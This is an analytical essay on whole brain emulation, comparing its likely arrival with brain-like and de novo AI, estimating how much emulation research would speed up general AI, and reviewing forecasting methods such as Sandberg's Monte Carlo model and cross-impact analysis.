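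Some people would go further and skip most of the neuroscience. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading" that proposed filling a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors and building a detailed virtual copy of it. The group would train an artificial network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one, and train a second network to predict the first network's weights from brain scans. The commenter adds that AI companies already do something similar when they train networks on pictures that people have captioned, since the captions contain traces of how human vision works.

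If that counts as a step towards emulation, so does training a language model on human writing, and there is then no clear line between emulation and de novo AI. A forecaster who asks which will come first should therefore decide beforehand how much of a model must come from brain measurements for it to count as an emulation.

### Would AI developers use the parts?

Some people already want to use findings about the brain to build AI, as Flourish's search for the brain's learning methods shows. Some advocates of emulation also count this spillover as a benefit. Schons describes emulation models as tools for studying nature's solutions so that people can use them elsewhere. The Foresight Institute's announcement of its *Neurotechnology Workshop* says that brain-computer interfaces and emulation may offer insights into building more human-like general AI.

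AI developers may want to use parts of a brain emulation but be unable to. A commenter on the 2026 post notes that developers can already read every weight and activation in their own models and still don't understand how the models work, so a brain scan might not teach them how the brain works either. The author could answer that developers don't need to understand a component to train it further. But the component would need to work with their existing models and chips, and a faithful model of a neuron would probably take far more computing power to run than an artificial neuron.

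The same commenter argues that AI companies are improving their models quickly anyway, so a leak from an emulation project would hardly matter. The author replies that supporters want emulations because a copied human could do something important that current AI can't, and that there would be little reason to build one otherwise. If the supporters are right, the project will have put that ability into a computer, probably in some partial form first, and AI developers will want it.

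This overlooks the reason many supporters originally gave, which was that they would trust an emulation. A copied person with no special abilities could still be valuable for having human values, and a developer would then have less to take from it. But the reply works only if people could trust emulations and find work for them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and that they are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work.

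### Which research to promote

Eth concludes that people who want emulation to come first should promote nanoscale probes, which he thinks emulation needs more than brain-like AI does. Brain-like AI might need only general principles that neuroscientists can find without such probes. He also thinks speeding up probe development is more practical than slowing down neuroscience, because far fewer people work on probes and nobody has to persuade a whole field to stop.

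Probes would also help brain-like AI and might let it arrive before de novo AI. Eth replies that a small push is more likely to change the order in which two technologies arrive if they would otherwise arrive close together. Emulation and brain-like AI may do so because they have similar requirements, while de novo AI is quite different and could arrive much earlier or later than either.

He gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how the argument works. Suppose that without probes, emulation would come 0 to 10 years after brain-like AI, and de novo AI would come between 30 years before and 30 years after brain-like AI. Every date within each range is equally likely, and the two gaps are independent. With probes, brain-like AI comes three years sooner and emulation six years sooner.

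| Chance of arriving first | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AI | 50% | 39% |
| Emulation | 0% | 17% |
| De novo AI | 50% | 44% |

The probes speed up brain-like AI but make it less likely to come first, provided that emulation and brain-like AI would otherwise arrive close together. If emulation would otherwise come 10 to 40 years after brain-like AI, three years would never change their order, and probes would raise brain-like AI's chance from 50% to 55%. Byrnes's examples suggest that the gap could be large.

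His view of the cortex raises another problem for Eth. If a connectome is fairly safe because it is a snapshot, then a probe that records how synapses change as an animal learns is much riskier, since one would expect to discover the learning rules from such recordings. The ability to record these changes makes probes useful for emulation, but it may also make them useful for developing brain-like AI.

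Byrnes would rather promote connectomics, and not only for emulation. He thinks human drives such as compassion come largely from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show which ones to study first, and the results might help developers give a brain-like AI good motives.

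The 2026 post expresses reluctance to accept even a small risk of speeding up AI in exchange. People have often claimed that their research would do much more for safety than for AI's abilities, but according to the post, the results have been bad and funders could not tell the good projects from the harmful ones. Byrnes agrees about the record but thinks each proposal should be judged on its merits, since a rule against any risk would rule out nearly all published work on AI safety. The post mainly favors delaying general AI for as long as possible, whereas Byrnes puts more weight on learning how to make it safe.

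*Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom thought promoting emulation would make more sense for someone who was pessimistic about people's ability to control AI without emulations, worried less about brain-like AI, or expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. Bostrom also worried that emulation would only postpone the danger, because de novo AI would probably follow and bring a second risky transition. Eth replies that fast-thinking emulations would handle that transition better than ordinary people.

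### How language models change the question

When Bostrom and Eth compared the routes, none had a clear lead. Language models have since put de novo AI well ahead. In the example with probes, if de novo AI would arrive 10 to 30 years before brain-like AI, it would come first with or without the probes, and the other two, which are close, would compete only for second place. Even the commenter who favours emulation gives it less than a 5% chance of keeping up with AI companies in an open market.

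The remaining danger is that partial emulations would improve de novo AI. This ordinary spillover could happen even if nobody built a separate brain-like AI. Part of an emulation must also do more now to be useful. A model that behaved like a person for 30 seconds would have astonished people in 2014, but the post's author compares its usefulness to that of a modern language model. Byrnes similarly says that language models are already excellent at applying what people know, so he worries only about parts that explain how a brain works out something new.

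Language models could also reverse the order assumed in early discussions. Salamon raised the possibility that a limited general AI could build the first emulations, which might then help to design more advanced AI. AI already does much of the neuron tracing. If it finishes a human connectome before anyone discovers the brain's learning rules, emulation will follow brain-like AI more closely than Bostrom expected, but the same AI might discover those rules first.

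Whether brain-like AI or emulation came first would matter most if governments banned developing larger language models for decades. The commenter who favours emulation thinks funding it would then be the safest course. The post's author thinks such funding would be one of the ways the ban failed, because laboratories would be searching for powerful learning algorithms under the name of emulation research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also finds that most of the value of investing in emulation now depends on a global ban that lasts until emulation matures, and considers such a ban unlikely.

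## How much emulation research would speed up general AI

Emulation research can speed up general AI only if it produces something AI developers can use before general AI arrives anyway. So far it has produced wiring maps, recordings of living neurons, and models of some animals' brains. Nearly all these models have fixed synapses, so they can't learn.

### What researchers have mapped, recorded and simulated

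The figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped | Recorded at the same time | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten animals | About half the neurons | Crawling in a virtual body, with 136 neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, but proofreading unfinished in 2025 | 70–80% of the neurons, about once a second | Single circuits, such as one that steadies the eyes |
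| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Roughly the upper third of the brain, cell by cell | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 cells fully proofread | About 100 neurons, during surgery | All 86 billion neurons, with mostly guessed wiring |

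The worm shows how little researchers can learn about a brain from its wiring map alone. They published the first map in 1986. According to Schons, a single computer chip could already run about 2,000 simple model neurons by then, so they had enough computing power for the worm's 300. But they didn't know how strongly each neuron affected the others. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside synapses.

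Zanichelli and colleagues describe the most complete worm model, BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It places 136 detailed neurons in a virtual body with 96 muscles. The body's movements change what the virtual worm senses, and it zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does. The team achieved this by adjusting the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings. Many other settings might have produced the same activity, so realistic crawling is weak evidence that the model's synapses match the real worm's.

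Simeon and colleagues left out the wiring and trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The group estimated, based on how quickly more data reduced the errors, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The human simulation is mainly a test of computers. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one researcher's brain, but such scans can't show individual neurons. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which would take about ten hours. Even a perfect computer would not have made the model behave like that researcher,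 because the scan didn't contain the necessary information.

### A fly brain with one fitted number

The most informative model so far is probably the one of a fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It contains more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from a real fly's connectome. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, like those on neuromorphic chips.

The connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons but not their strength. Shiu and colleagues assumed that every synapse in the brain is equally strong:

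effect of neuron i on neuron j = W × s_i × n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron i to neuron j, and W is the strength of a single synapse. The sign s_i is +1 if neuron i excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The team took these signs from earlier predictions of the chemical each neuron releases. If a neuron receives 30 synapses from an excitatory neuron and 10 from an inhibitory one, and both spike once, the combined effect is 30W − 10W = 20W.

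W was the only number they fitted. Biologists already knew that when a fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, the part it feeds with. The team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second and adjusted W until MN9 reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate. They took the neurons' other properties, such as how fast the voltage leaks away, from earlier studies.

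They then tested the model on experiments they had not used to set W. They activated neurons that sense sugar, water or bitter tastes, and neurons in the antenna that detect touch, and checked which other neurons responded. They also compared the effects of switching off neurons in the model with the effects of silencing the same neurons in flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of 164 predictions were correct. The model also led to the new finding that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

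A single fitted number can't store the answers to 164 experiments, so most of the model's success must come from the wiring and the signs. This makes its score better evidence than the same score from a large trained network would be. However, Shiu is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, so their assessment is not independent. The score also doesn't measure how hard the predictions were. If most of the neurons tested had no effect on feeding, a model could score well by predicting no effect every time.

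The model leaves out much of what a fly's brain does. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. This hides some inhibition, since inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. The model also omits direct electrical connections between neurons and treats dopamine as a simple excitatory signal. Schons notes that the virtual fly doesn't fly, socialise, sing or learn.

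A second fly model is closer to AI. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. Training set the unknown values, such as the strength of each type of connection. Some cells in the network came to respond most strongly to particular directions of motion, as cells in real flies do. The network reproduced this pattern much less well when the researchers changed the wiring or the signs of the connections (whether they excite or inhibit).

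### Virtual bodies

A virtual fly's movement may have nothing to do with the connectome, even if a video of it walking suggests that someone has emulated a fly's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two detailed virtual fly bodies. One, by Vaxenburg and colleagues, has 67 segments and can walk, fly and make sudden turns. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained partly by reward and partly by copying the paths of real flies.

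The other body, NeuroMechFly, walks, grooms itself and follows scents around obstacles. Its developers later connected it to the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues so that it could follow another fly. In that task, the visual processing was partly based on real wiring, but the leg movements were not necessarily.

Anyone judging a claim of an embodied fly emulation therefore needs to know which parts of the behaviour come from the connectome and which from a trained controller. A good test is to silence the same neuron in the model and in a real fly, and see whether their behaviour changes in the same way. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding and grooming circuits, but their model had no body, so they inferred behaviour from the activity of the neurons that control it.

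### What AI developers could take from these models

Most of the researchers behind these models were trying to explain an animal and borrowed heavily from AI to do so. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their network much as engineers train an image-recognition system. Other groups used convolutional networks, transformers and reinforcement learning. This shows that AI helps emulation research, but not that emulation research helps AI.

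The best evidence that an emulation had improved AI would be a test like the one in 2020, in which an artificial visual cortex made some image networks more robust. That cortex was based on older studies of individual cells and didn't require an emulation. The artificial network based on the fly's visual wiring could be tested in a similar way. So far, tests show that it can detect motion and that it resembles a fly's visual system, but not that fly wiring would improve a modern vision model.

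The brain's learning rules would probably be the most valuable thing to borrow, but these models provide the least information about them. Some changes to synapses last less than a second, others build up over minutes or hours, and new synapses form over days or weeks. Researchers would have to look at the same synapses repeatedly in a living animal to observe the slower changes, but the methods for mapping a whole brain work only on dead tissue.

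A complete fly emulation would have to solve this problem, because flies learn. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten features and found none that scored highly on all of them. Their plan is to collect fuller data from small animals, which could reveal something about learning that AI developers don't know. Current models don't provide that knowledge, so any estimate of how much emulation will speed up AI is a forecast about future discoveries.

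### The one-day estimate

A memo posted online in 2026 estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring general AI forward by about a day. Its author says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote the appendices, including the one with this calculation. That is a reason to check the calculation, which is short enough to rebuild:

days gained = 365 × N × ($100 million / S)

N is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and S is the amount the world spends each year on neuroscience that could help AI. The memo's central values are 3% for N and about $1.4 billion for S, which give 0.8 days.

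The formula doesn't include the number of years until general AI, because it cancels out. If general AI is ten years away and N is 3%, neuroscience contributes 0.3 years of that progress. The world spends $14 billion on the relevant neuroscience over the decade, so an extra $100 million adds 0.7% to that spending. Multiplying 0.3 years by 0.7% gives 0.8 days. If general AI were 20 years away, neuroscience would contribute twice as much progress, but the $100 million would be half as large a share of the spending, so the result would be the same. The appendix labels its result "per year of AI timeline", which would be correct only if someone spent $100 million every year.

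The value of N is the weakest part. The appendix lists 20 major innovations in deep learning and rates neuroscience's influence as strong on two (the idea of a neural network and convolutional networks), weak on five and absent on thirteen. If a weak influence counts as half, neuroscience's share is 4.5 out of 20, or about 22%. For innovations since 2011, it is 1 out of 13, or about 8%. The memo uses similar figures of 20% and 5%, and treats the contribution over the last five years as negligible.

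Counting innovations this way treats them as equally important. The neural network counts for no more than Adam, a popular method for adjusting weights during training, although Adam would be useless without neural networks. But the importance of an idea from 1958 is weak evidence of what researchers will discover with the next $100 million. The recent record is more relevant, and it supports a low N.

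### Checking the money

The memo gives three figures for S or something very close to it. Its main text puts global spending on all basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, a figure the author took from another report and couldn't trace to a source. One part of the appendix estimates $2–4 billion for basic neuroscience relevant to computation, and another estimates $1–2 billion. The first figure is too low if either of the others is right, because a part of basic neuroscience can't cost more than the whole. The memo puts spending on all neuroscience, most of it on diseases, at about $30 billion.

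| Assumptions | N | S | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo's low estimate | 1% | $2 billion | 0.2 |
| Memo's central estimate | 3% | $1.4 billion | 0.8 |
| Memo's high estimate | 10% | $1 billion | 3.7 |
| Central N, highest spending figure | 3% | $4 billion | 0.3 |
| Central N, lowest spending figure | 3% | $0.5 billion | 2.2 |
| N from the whole history of AI, lowest spending figure | 20% | $0.5 billion | 14.6 |

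Uncertainty about funding therefore changes the estimated speed-up about eightfold, from 0.3 to 2.2 days. Even the combination of assumptions most favourable to neuroscience gives a speed-up of about two weeks.

The memo puts global spending on AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year. If $100 million spent on neuroscience helped AI as much as $100 million spent on AI research, it would add about 0.07% to a year's effort and bring general AI forward by about a quarter of a day. The central estimate of 0.8 days therefore implies that relevant neuroscience helps AI about three times as much per dollar as AI research does. That could be true, because companies may neglect basic research that their competitors could also use. But it means the estimate favors neuroscience more than it first appears to.

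### What a believer in partial emulations would change

The formula treats emulation research as average neuroscience. Someone who expects partial emulations to transform AI would reject that assumption. They might think most neuroscience will never help AI, but a well-chosen emulation project could find the brain's learning rules. For them, the important input is the chance of such a breakthrough.

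The appendix also includes a breakthrough scenario for neuroscience as a whole, with a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings general AI forward by five years. This averages one year gained per decade, so N is 10%. With funding at $1.4 billion a year, a $100 million project gets 0.7% of the decade's total and therefore has a 0.14% chance of making the discovery. The expected gain is 2.6 days.

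A believer would replace the 0.14%. The table below still assumes that the discovery saves five years, and "chance" means the probability that AI developers get the discovery only because of the $100 million.

| Chance that the project makes the difference | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400 | 0.8 days |
| 0.14% | 2.6 days |
| 1% | 18 days |
| 5% | 3 months |
| 20% | 1 year |

The first row gives the same result as the memo's central estimate. For the result to reach 1%, emulation research would have to be about seven times as likely per dollar to produce the breakthrough as other relevant neuroscience, and about 35 times as likely for it to reach 5%.

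Seven times is possible. The memo puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so $100 million could pay for work that nobody can currently afford. Researchers could also spend the money directly on studying the rules by which neurons learn. Another appendix, also mostly by Claude, outlines an experiment in which researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate each one, preserve it, and measure how its molecules had changed. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rules. If the rules depend heavily on context, researchers might need 100 million measurements, which would cost $5–10 billion, and $100 million would cover only 1–2% of that.

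Thirty-five times is much harder to defend. If most of the money went on mapping adult brains, the project would probably reveal little about learning, for the reasons Byrnes gives. Even if the project found a useful rule, other neuroscientists might otherwise have found it a year or two later, in which case the project wouldn't deserve credit for the full five years.

The type of project therefore matters more than the exact funding figures. A wiring map with no data on learning could easily have less effect than the one-day estimate, while a successful project on learning rules could have hundreds of times more. An average speedup of 18 days could also mean a 99% chance of no effect and a 1% chance of losing five years to prepare for general AI, so someone worried about that loss would want to know its probability as well as the average.

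### What experts expected a decade ago

Experts once expected neuroscience to contribute much more than the estimate in the memo. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. The 170 respondents could choose more than one. About 48% chose cognitive science, 42% chose algorithms from computational neuroscience, 40% chose artificial neural networks and 29% chose whole brain emulation.

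The groups in Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey disagreed sharply about emulation. About 46% of respondents from conferences on general AI chose it, but none of the 29 from a list of the most cited AI researchers did. People who attend conferences on general AI may have thought harder about the question, or they may have gone because they already found such ideas plausible. The survey also didn't ask how much time each approach would save, so its percentages can't replace N in the formula.

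The success of language models since then is evidence, so far, against the views of respondents who expected the most from cognitive science or emulation. Neural networks ranked fairly high on the list, but few people in 2013 would have predicted how much making them larger would improve them.

### Emulation dates and AI dates

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, between 2029 and 2034, probably for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

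He calls the mouse and human dates optimistic. The mouse emulation could easily take ten more years and the human one 20 to 50 more, which would put the first human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. He also expects it to be a generic human brain, built from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality.

The memo's author expects general AI by 2046, and probably between 2031 and 2036. If so, a human emulation would come too late to help develop it. A mouse emulation might arrive at about the same time as general AI, and a fly emulation perhaps a few years earlier. Only work on small brains, or early results from work on larger ones, could then speed up general AI.

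Someone who expects general AI in 2050 should reach a different conclusion, because AI developers might have 10 to 20 years to learn from an emulated mouse before general AI arrives. The formula for the one-day estimate gives the same result whatever the arrival date, because that date cancels out. It assumes that money spent on neuroscience starts helping AI at once. If the results take ten years to reach AI, $100 million spent today would have no effect on general AI that arrives in eight years, but it could affect general AI that arrives in 24.

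General AI would probably speed up emulation much more than emulation would speed up general AI. The memo's author thinks a human emulation could follow general AI by as little as a year or so, because AI could do the proofreading and much of the modelling. The physical work would still take time, partly because researchers should, in the author's view, practise on mice first. Schons is more doubtful that AI could speed up the whole process that much.

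The memo also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before general AI arrives would make the first human emulation follow it about 0.3 months, or nine days, sooner. The gain is small because AI would quickly redo most of the earlier work. The same money would bring general AI forward by only one day, but both figures rest on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

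## How to forecast technologies that depend on one another

Forecasting when whole brain emulation will arrive means combining forecasts for computing, scanning and neuroscience. Even with sound probability estimates for each, a forecaster still has to judge whether advances in the three fields tend to come early or late together.

### Three developments with even odds

Suppose three developments each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. If they are independent, like three coin tosses, the chance that all three arrive by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The chance that none arrives is also 12.5%, so the chance that at least one does is 87.5%.

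Now suppose the three share a cause, such as cheaper computing. A Gaussian copula is a standard way to add this dependence without changing the odds of any single development. Each development gets a hidden score from a bell curve centred on zero, and it arrives in time if its score is above zero. The forecaster then chooses how strongly the scores correlate. For a correlation of 0.5, each score can consist of two equally important parts:

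score of development i = (S + E_i) / √2

S is the part that all three developments share, and E_i is the part specific to development i. S and the three E's are independent draws from the same bell curve. Development i arrives in time if S + E_i is above zero, that is, if E_i is larger than −S.

All three therefore arrive if −S is the smallest of the four numbers −S, E₁, E₂ and E₃. Because the bell curve is symmetric, −S has the same distribution as the other three, so each of the four is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that all three arrive is therefore 25%. None arrives if −S is the largest, which is also 25% likely, so the chance that at least one arrives is 75%.

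| Correlation between the scores | All three arrive | At least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

In every row, 1.5 developments arrive on average. Correlation makes successes more likely to occur together, which raises the probability that all the developments arrive and the probability that none do.

When developments are correlated, the arrival of one should also raise a forecaster's estimate for the others. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a second development rises from 50% to 67% once one has arrived, and the chance of the third is 75% once two have arrived. If the developments were independent, the chances would stay at 50%.

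### Prerequisites and alternative routes

When a technology has several prerequisites, its forecast depends on the probability that all of them arrive. Brain emulation, for example, needs advances in hardware, scanning and neuroscience. A forecaster who multiplies their separate probabilities will be too pessimistic if the three tend to succeed together.

When there are alternative routes to general AI, the relevant probability is that at least one succeeds. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, reports his point that having several possible routes makes it more likely that people will get there by one of them. But a forecaster who treats the routes as independent will exaggerate this benefit, because one event could block them all. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) said that a catastrophe could prevent people from ever creating the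 kinds of digital mind that would take longest to develop.

AI already traces most of the neurons in brain maps, so it is hard to accept the claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that emulation is a pathway "independent of machine learning advances". The review also says, more plausibly, that progress or stagnation in deep learning may affect emulation differently from other routes.

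Correlation affects expected dates in the same way as odds. Suppose two technologies will each arrive in either 2040 or 2060, with equal chances. If they are independent, the later one arrives in 2060 three times out of four, so its average date is 2055, and the average date of the earlier one is 2045. If they always arrive together, both averages are 2050. Correlation therefore brings forward the expected date of a project that needs both technologies and delays that of a project that needs only whichever arrives first.

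The effect of correlation depends on how similar the routes' odds are. Suppose de novo AI has a 60% chance of reaching general AI by some date, brain-like AI 20% and emulation 5%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If the less likely routes succeed only in futures where de novo AI does too, it is 60%. So if one route is much more likely to succeed than the others, its own odds matter much more than the correlation. Routes can also be negatively correlated, for instance because they compete for the same chips. The chance that at least one succeeds could then be as high as 85%.

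When a technology has three prerequisites with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 10%, the chance of getting all three is 8.6% if they are independent and at most 10% however they are correlated. A forecaster would do better to study the third prerequisite than to estimate the correlation.

### Sandberg's model of emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied this kind of reasoning to emulation. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to show how often each result occurs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each in four steps:

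1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, which sets the computing power required. The draws centre on a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour.
2. Draw a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computing power per dollar. Hardware is ready when the budget buys enough.
3. Draw a date within the next 30 years when serious, industrial-scale research begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, with a standard deviation of ten years.
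4. Draw a date for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model. It counts from the same starting date but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because this step is the hardest to predict.

The emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

arrival date = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

The median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware arrived last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

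These dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In the other 20%, computing power levelled off before there was enough for emulation. The model's chance of emulation by 2064 is therefore 50% of 80%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the chance by 2064 as about 50%, leaving out the condition that emulation arrives, and credits the figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap instead of the 2014 model.

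Sandberg advises readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since most of the inputs are his own guesses. The model is useful mainly because a reader can change a guess and see how the predictions change.

### What the shared starting date does

In one scenario, research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 35, so they are ready in 2042 and 2065. If hardware is ready in 2055, emulation arrives in 2065. Starting research five years earlier would bring scanning and neuroscience forward by five years, so emulation would arrive in 2060. Starting 15 years earlier would bring neuroscience forward to 2050, but emulation would not arrive until the hardware was ready in 2055.

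The shared start makes the scanning and neuroscience dates correlate, and we can estimate how strongly. If every starting date in the 30 years is equally likely, the variance of the starting date is 30²/12, or 75. Scanning adds a variance of 10², or 100, and neuroscience adds 30², or 900. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the typical total:

75 / √(175 × 975) = 0.18

Sandberg turns negative durations into positive ones, which narrows the spreads and might raise the correlation to about 0.3. The correlation is weak either way, because most of the uncertainty about neuroscience is unrelated to when the work starts.

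Readers can also update the model by changing the starting date, which marks Sandberg's shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at a whole brain. Schons wrote in 2026 that the field still needs to industrialise. If the start could fall anywhere between 2014 and 2044 and had not happened by 2026, its average date moves from 2029 to 2035. The average dates for scanning and neuroscience also move six years later, while the date for hardware stays the same.

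### The links Sandberg left out

Sandberg names several links that a better model would include. Good scanning methods should speed up neuroscience, and better neuroscience should improve scanning. The model has no such feedback, so a breakthrough in scanning doesn't change the neuroscience date. The model also leaves out storage, which Sandberg expected to be sufficient many years before processing power. Including it would have meant estimating how closely storage and processing power will advance together.

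A forecast can go wrong when its model omits a link between technologies. In a separate calculation, Sandberg combined the emulation scenarios with scenarios for how efficiently computers will use energy, and drew the two independently. Some of the resulting emulations needed more electricity than the whole world produces. Sandberg points out that very good hardware and very good energy efficiency would probably come together. Drawing them separately produces some unlikely futures in which computers are cheap and powerful but extremely wasteful.

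The most important omission may be a link from hardware to neuroscience. Sandberg's neuroscience step includes the computer vision needed to interpret scans, and computer vision has improved partly because of cheaper chips, so the neuroscience date should tend to be earlier if computing advances quickly. Including this link would make early emulation somewhat more likely, and would also make late dates more likely if progress in computing stalled.

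### Which prerequisite comes last

How much warning people get depends on which prerequisite for brain emulation arrives last, as Bostrom also noted. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone will be able to see that emulating a human needs only bigger computers. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure. If scanning comes last, there may be many emulations of only a few people.

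A late breakthrough in neuroscience would also have larger effects. Suppose hardware is good enough to run one emulation for $1 million, the price of computing halves every two years, and the breakthrough comes 20 years later. $1 million would then run about 1,000 emulations from the first day. Sandberg calls this an overshoot. In a quarter of all his scenarios, the overshoot was a factor of several billion or more, though he questions how seriously to take the most extreme cases.

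Hardware may be a less likely bottleneck now than in 2014. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a moderately detailed human emulation would need a computing cluster close in capability to Colossus, a large AI data centre owned by xAI. If that level of detail is enough, computers of about the right size already exist, but nobody can yet scan a human brain or turn the scan into a working model. If an emulation has to include the state of individual proteins, hardware could still be the last technology to arrive, or never be good enough.

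### How the hardware data change the dates

Sandberg repeated the calculation with a different history of computing, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and then with a different curve fitted to the original data.

| | Main version | Nordhaus's data | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
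| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | Never happens |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Nearly always |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |

With Nordhaus's data, the chance of emulation by 2059 is only about 25%. The median arrival date is 2059, five years earlier than in the other version, but it leaves out the 51% of scenarios in which emulation never arrives. The Nordhaus version is more pessimistic over the long run, because in many of its slow-hardware scenarios emulation never arrives, rather than arriving late.

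The exponential version assumes that computing power grows at a steady rate and never levels off. It is less optimistic than that suggests, because its curve follows the slower long-term trend and misses a speedup after 2000. Using this curve moves the median by about 50 years, with the same assumptions about scanning and neuroscience. A reader who sees only "2064" can't tell how much that date depends on the choice of curve.

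### Bottlenecks that nobody listed

A model with three prerequisites can be badly wrong if the technology needs six. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most emulation forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation needs, and that one of those left out may be slow to develop. Since a technology can't arrive until its last prerequisite does, adding a prerequisite to the model can only make the forecast date later or leave it unchanged.

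Suppose each of three listed prerequisites has an 80% chance of being ready by 2060. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 51%. If the forecaster overlooked three more independent prerequisites, each also at 80%, the chance that all six are ready is only 26%. Positive correlation would make the drop smaller, because the other three would be more likely to be ready if the first three were.

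In 1986, a forecaster who thought emulating the worm *C. elegans* required only a wiring map and enough computing power would have expected an emulation almost at once, but researchers still lacked measurements of how strongly the worm's neurons affect one another.

Alstott also argues that forecasters can often identify a bottleneck from rough forecasts. If three technologies are expected in about 2040, 2045 and 2070, errors of ten years in either direction don't change which one comes last. Researchers who want emulation sooner should then work on the third. This method works only for technologies that forecasters have thought to list, so Alstott recommends describing the whole network in detail.

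### Asking experts about every pair

Cross-impact analysis estimates the links between events by asking experts about pairs of events. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) traces it to *Future*, a game he and Olaf Helmer designed in the 1960s for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the odds of others.

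In the full method, experts first estimate the probability of each event. They then say how probable each event would be if another one happened. For example, suppose an expert gives these probabilities for 2040:

- Event A, researchers finish a mouse connectome: 50%
- Event B, AI takes over most proofreading: 60%

The next question is how likely A would be if B happened. Gordon uses the same two probabilities to show that some answers are impossible. Out of 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60. They must happen together in at least 10 futures, since 50 + 60 is 10 more than 100, and at most in 50. The answer must therefore lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17% and 83%. In general,

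(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

If the lower limit is negative, zero replaces it, and if the upper limit is above 1, 1 replaces it.

Suppose the expert answers 70%. Then 70% of the 60 futures with B, or 42, also have A, and simple subtraction gives the rest:

| | B happens | B doesn't happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| A doesn't happen | 18 | 32 | 50 |
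| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The expert's answers also determine two other probabilities. If B doesn't happen, the chance of A is 8/40, or 20%. If A happens, the chance of B is 42/50, or 84%. An expert who gave 65% for the second probability would contradict the earlier answer, even though 65% is within the limits.

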